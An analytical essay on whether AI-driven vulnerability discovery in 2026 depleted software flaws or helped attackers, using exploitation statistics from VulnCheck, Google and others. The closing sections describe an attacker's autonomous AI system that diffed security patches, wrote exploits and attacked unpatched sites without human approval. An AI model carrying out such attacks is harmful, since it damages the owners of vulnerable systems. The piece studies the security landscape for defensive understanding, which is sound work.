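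Lbath and colleagues describe this as a disagreement over whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "plentiful", terms they take from Bruce Schneier. They cite two older studies with opposing findings. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, while *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that vulnerabilities in OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

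The crash flaw from 1998 was in OpenBSD when Ozment and Schechter published their study, and it stayed there for another 20 years until Mythos Preview found it in 2026. A decline in discoveries can mean that searchers have run out of flaws their methods can find, while many others remain. This one flaw shows that the audits had not found everything, but it doesn't show how many others they missed.

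The same disagreement returned in 2026, when people began to call the surge the "Vulnpocalypse". In August, Heather Adkins, a long-standing member of Google's security team, posted a conceptual graph in which the surge ends. Lbath and colleagues list it among the forecasts that discoveries will fall once the existing code has been searched. They place two developers on the other side: Alex Gaynor, who wrote *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* in July, and Daniel Stenberg of curl, who wrote *Approaching zero bugs?* in April. Both argue that fixing bugs one at a time does not lead to flawless software.

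These positions are partly compatible. In the model above, the surge ends but discoveries never reach zero, because developers keep adding flaws. Adkins could be right about the surge while Gaynor and Stenberg are right that fixing individual bugs won't be enough. Their views would conflict about the next few years if the stock of existing flaws is so large that a sweep barely reduces it, or if fixes often create new flaws.

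A lasting fall in discoveries requires a lower I, which means writing code with fewer flaws. Android provides good evidence that this can work. Lbath and colleagues report that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, as Google moved new code to languages that prevent such bugs. However, this change took six years and involved one type of flaw at one company.

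Some people expect AI to help defenders eventually but make the next year or two dangerous. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects a "critical window of risk" before developers build AI searches into their work and produce code that is harder to attack. Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's essay, makes a similar forecast in a follow-up. According to PulseAugur's *AI vulnerability discovery to favor defense after bumpy 2026-2027 transition*, Chauvin compares earlier searches to sparse sampling of the code and AI searches to dense sampling. In Chauvin's view, Mythos Preview has already found a large share of the severe flaws, so later models may find fewer.

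So far, the public records do not show a decline. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of exhaustion in the code that they could date, and severe bugs at least ten years old were still appearing several times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. This is evidence that the first months of AI search had not used up most of the old bugs, but much weaker evidence that flaws are plentiful. Most of the dated flaws come from the Linux kernel. Better models also kept arriving during those months, so discoveries could have risen even as the number of remaining flaws fell. Records also lag behind discovery, and Anthropic alone had thousands of reports waiting for a fix in November.

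A better test would run the same version of a tool, with the same budget, on the same program every few months. If each run found fewer old flaws than the last, the number left that the tool could find would be shrinking, even if the worldwide count of discovered flaws was still rising. If each run found as many as the last despite the fixes, the program would still contain many more flaws than the tool could find in one run.

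### Whether attacks followed the discoveries

If the new discoveries had mainly helped attackers, more flaws should have come under attack, or attacks should have started sooner after publication. VulnCheck and Google both count exploited flaws, but they seem to disagree:

| Count | Period | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: flaws disclosed and exploited within the period | January–August 2026 | 141 | 67% more per month than in 2025 |
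| VulnCheck: flaws of any age whose exploitation first came to light in the period | January–June 2026 | 495 | 10% more than in the previous six months |
| VulnCheck: flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | January–June 2026 | about 200 | much the same as in 2024 and 2025 |

VulnCheck and Google measured different things. Garrity reports that in VulnCheck's data, 304 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a month before the first evidence of an attack, and 55 for at least four years. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, mostly in WordPress plugins. Google's count is much narrower, so a similar increase in number produces a much larger percentage. Google's increase of about 7 flaws a month would come to 42 over half a year, close to VulnCheck's 10% increase of about 45, though they need not be the same flaws.

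Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, or 10.6 a month, and 17.6 a month in the first eight months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this as growth of almost 100%, but its own monthly averages, 10.5 and 18, give about 70%. If such counts vary like a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the increase is 30% to 110%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

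The number of exploited flaws rose by two thirds, but disclosures grew faster, so the exploited share fell slightly. Dividing Google's count of 127 exploited flaws by the 47,801 records of 2025 gives 0.27%. Help Net Security puts the share for 2026 at 0.23%, or about one flaw in 431.

Almost all of the growth came from flaws that Google rates "high risk". Google counted 28 exploited flaws with this rating in all of 2025 and 75 by the end of August 2026, which is four times as many per month. The remaining exploited flaws went from 99 in twelve months to 66 in eight, a steady rate of 8.25 per month. Google's rating is separate from the usual severity score. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, explains that a high-risk flaw lets attackers directly harm their targets without overcoming a major obstacle, and that attacks on it are usually reliable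 and possible on a wide scale.

According to Woollacott, disclosures of high-risk flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Attackers may therefore have exploited more of these flaws without becoming more skilled, because finders published more of them.

Google also separates zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, from n-days, for which a fix is already public. Infosecurity Magazine reports that exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If these are part of the overall averages of 10.5 and 18, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7 and account for 60% of the overall growth. Much of the rise in zero-days comes from August, which had 22, and without that month the 2026 average would be about 9.4.

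The growth in n-days could come from attackers using AI to study fixes, or from defenders publishing more serious flaws. Google considers the first explanation possible but does not claim to have shown it.

### Are AI-found flaws exploited more often?

Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 AI-attributed flaws in VulnCheck's tracker. Garrity compares this with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and concludes that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others.

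The 1.4% is the number of flaws of any age newly known to be exploited in the half-year, divided by the number of records published in that period, whereas the AI-labelled flaws are nearly all recent. A fairer comparison would use only recent flaws for the general rate too. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, which is about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 records published in the half-year. Adding all flaws first exploited between one month and one year after publication would raise this to about 1%, though some of those flaws date from 2025.

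On this basis, attackers may have exploited AI-labelled flaws somewhat more often than other recent ones. But with only 14 cases, the 95% interval around 1.3% runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a rate two or three times as high. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the main AI search programmes started only in April and May. Attackers therefore had little or no time to exploit most of their finds before the end of June.

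A higher rate would also have an innocent explanation. Help Net Security reports that half of the flaws Google thought AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Attackers value such flaws, but Google thinks the difference is largely because research programmes often point their AI agents at important infrastructure.

One of the exploited flaws shows how a defensive discovery can help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets support staff control other people's computers. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw, and five more groups followed within a week. The attackers needed only the public information and customers who had not yet installed the fix.

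### The time from disclosure to attack

AI could also help attackers exploit flaws sooner. Lbath and colleagues tested this with the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They looked only at flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of getting a CVE record. For these, the yearly median wait has stayed between 2 and 5 days since 2022. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code did not appear sooner either, with a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

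The 90-day limit makes 2026 comparable with earlier years, since nobody can yet know which 2026 flaws will be attacked after a year. But it can hide some changes. If AI let attackers exploit a flaw on day 60 instead of day 200, that flaw would enter the sample with a wait of 60 days, and the median wait could rise even though attacks had become faster.

VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This seems to contradict the result above, but it probably doesn't reflect a general speeding-up of attacks. That should have raised the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, or at least the number exploited within a month. The share fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number didn't rise noticeably. The median includes flaws of any age, so it depends on how many very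 old flaws attackers happen to pick up. It also tends to fall when more flaws are published, because recent flaws then make up more of what attackers can choose from.

Attacks sped up much more before AI could have been the cause. Lbath and colleagues cite estimates by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, of the average time from a fix to the first observed attack. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and then to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning the average attack came a week before the fix. An analyst who compared only 2019 with 2026 might wrongly attribute the whole change to AI.

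### Why attack counts do not measure attackers' ability

Steady exploitation does not show that attackers lack the ability to exploit more. Let A be the number of flaws that attackers could exploit, u the share they actually use, and d the share of those uses that someone detects and reports. The number of known exploited flaws is

E = A · u · d.

If attackers can exploit 1,000 flaws (A), use 20% of them (u) and are caught using 70% of those, E is 140. If AI doubles A to 2,000 but attackers still have only enough people and time to use 200, u falls to 10% and E is still 140.

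Attackers may gain little from finding new flaws because so many old ones still work. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Better bug-finding tools also don't reduce the work of moving through a victim's network, stealing data and collecting a ransom.

Detection is also incomplete. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to observe attacks, and Garrity reports that they recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, of which only 12 were in CISA's catalogue. If an attacker uses a secret flaw against only a few targets, the flaw may not appear in any catalogue for years. Attacks that AI makes harder to detect or more selective could therefore increase without raising E.

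Defenders may also have prevented some attacks by fixing flaws first, so A could stay level even while attackers' tools improved. In Mosk's comparison, the number of exploited flaws at firms with Mythos Preview did not change significantly. That result fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that attackers were not using AI much.

Even the share of published flaws that are exploited is an unreliable guide. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several catalogues, counted 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. It never divides this figure by the number of CVE records, because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue records, which raised the number published without affecting the catalogues. A fall in the exploited share may therefore partly reflect this change in recording.

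Defenders' discoveries are just as poor a measure of what attackers do with AI. A vendor that scans its own products has the source code, engineers who know it and often free use of the best models. Outside attackers may have only the finished program and a weaker model. But a vendor has to find and fix nearly all the serious flaws, while an attacker needs only one they can exploit. If AI helps a vendor remove 500 flaws but leaves one that an attacker finds, readers can learn almost nothing about the attack from the count of 500.

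Direct evidence that attackers use AI has to come from attacks themselves. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI, which a criminal group had planned to use on a large scale. In November, Google described a more autonomous system that it calls exploit_agent. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The system compared website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it without human approval at sites still running the old version.

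Google says that this was the first time it had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them "without a human in the loop". The server shows that at least one attacker could automate n-day attacks from start to finish, but not how common such systems are. The discovery is also too recent to affect the figures from VulnCheck or from Lbath and colleagues. Each time a vendor publishes a fix, such a system has another flaw to try. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which updates for ordinary desktop programs could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in a company. Until those machines have the update, a flaw that AI helped a defender find may be easier to attack than it was before the fix was published.
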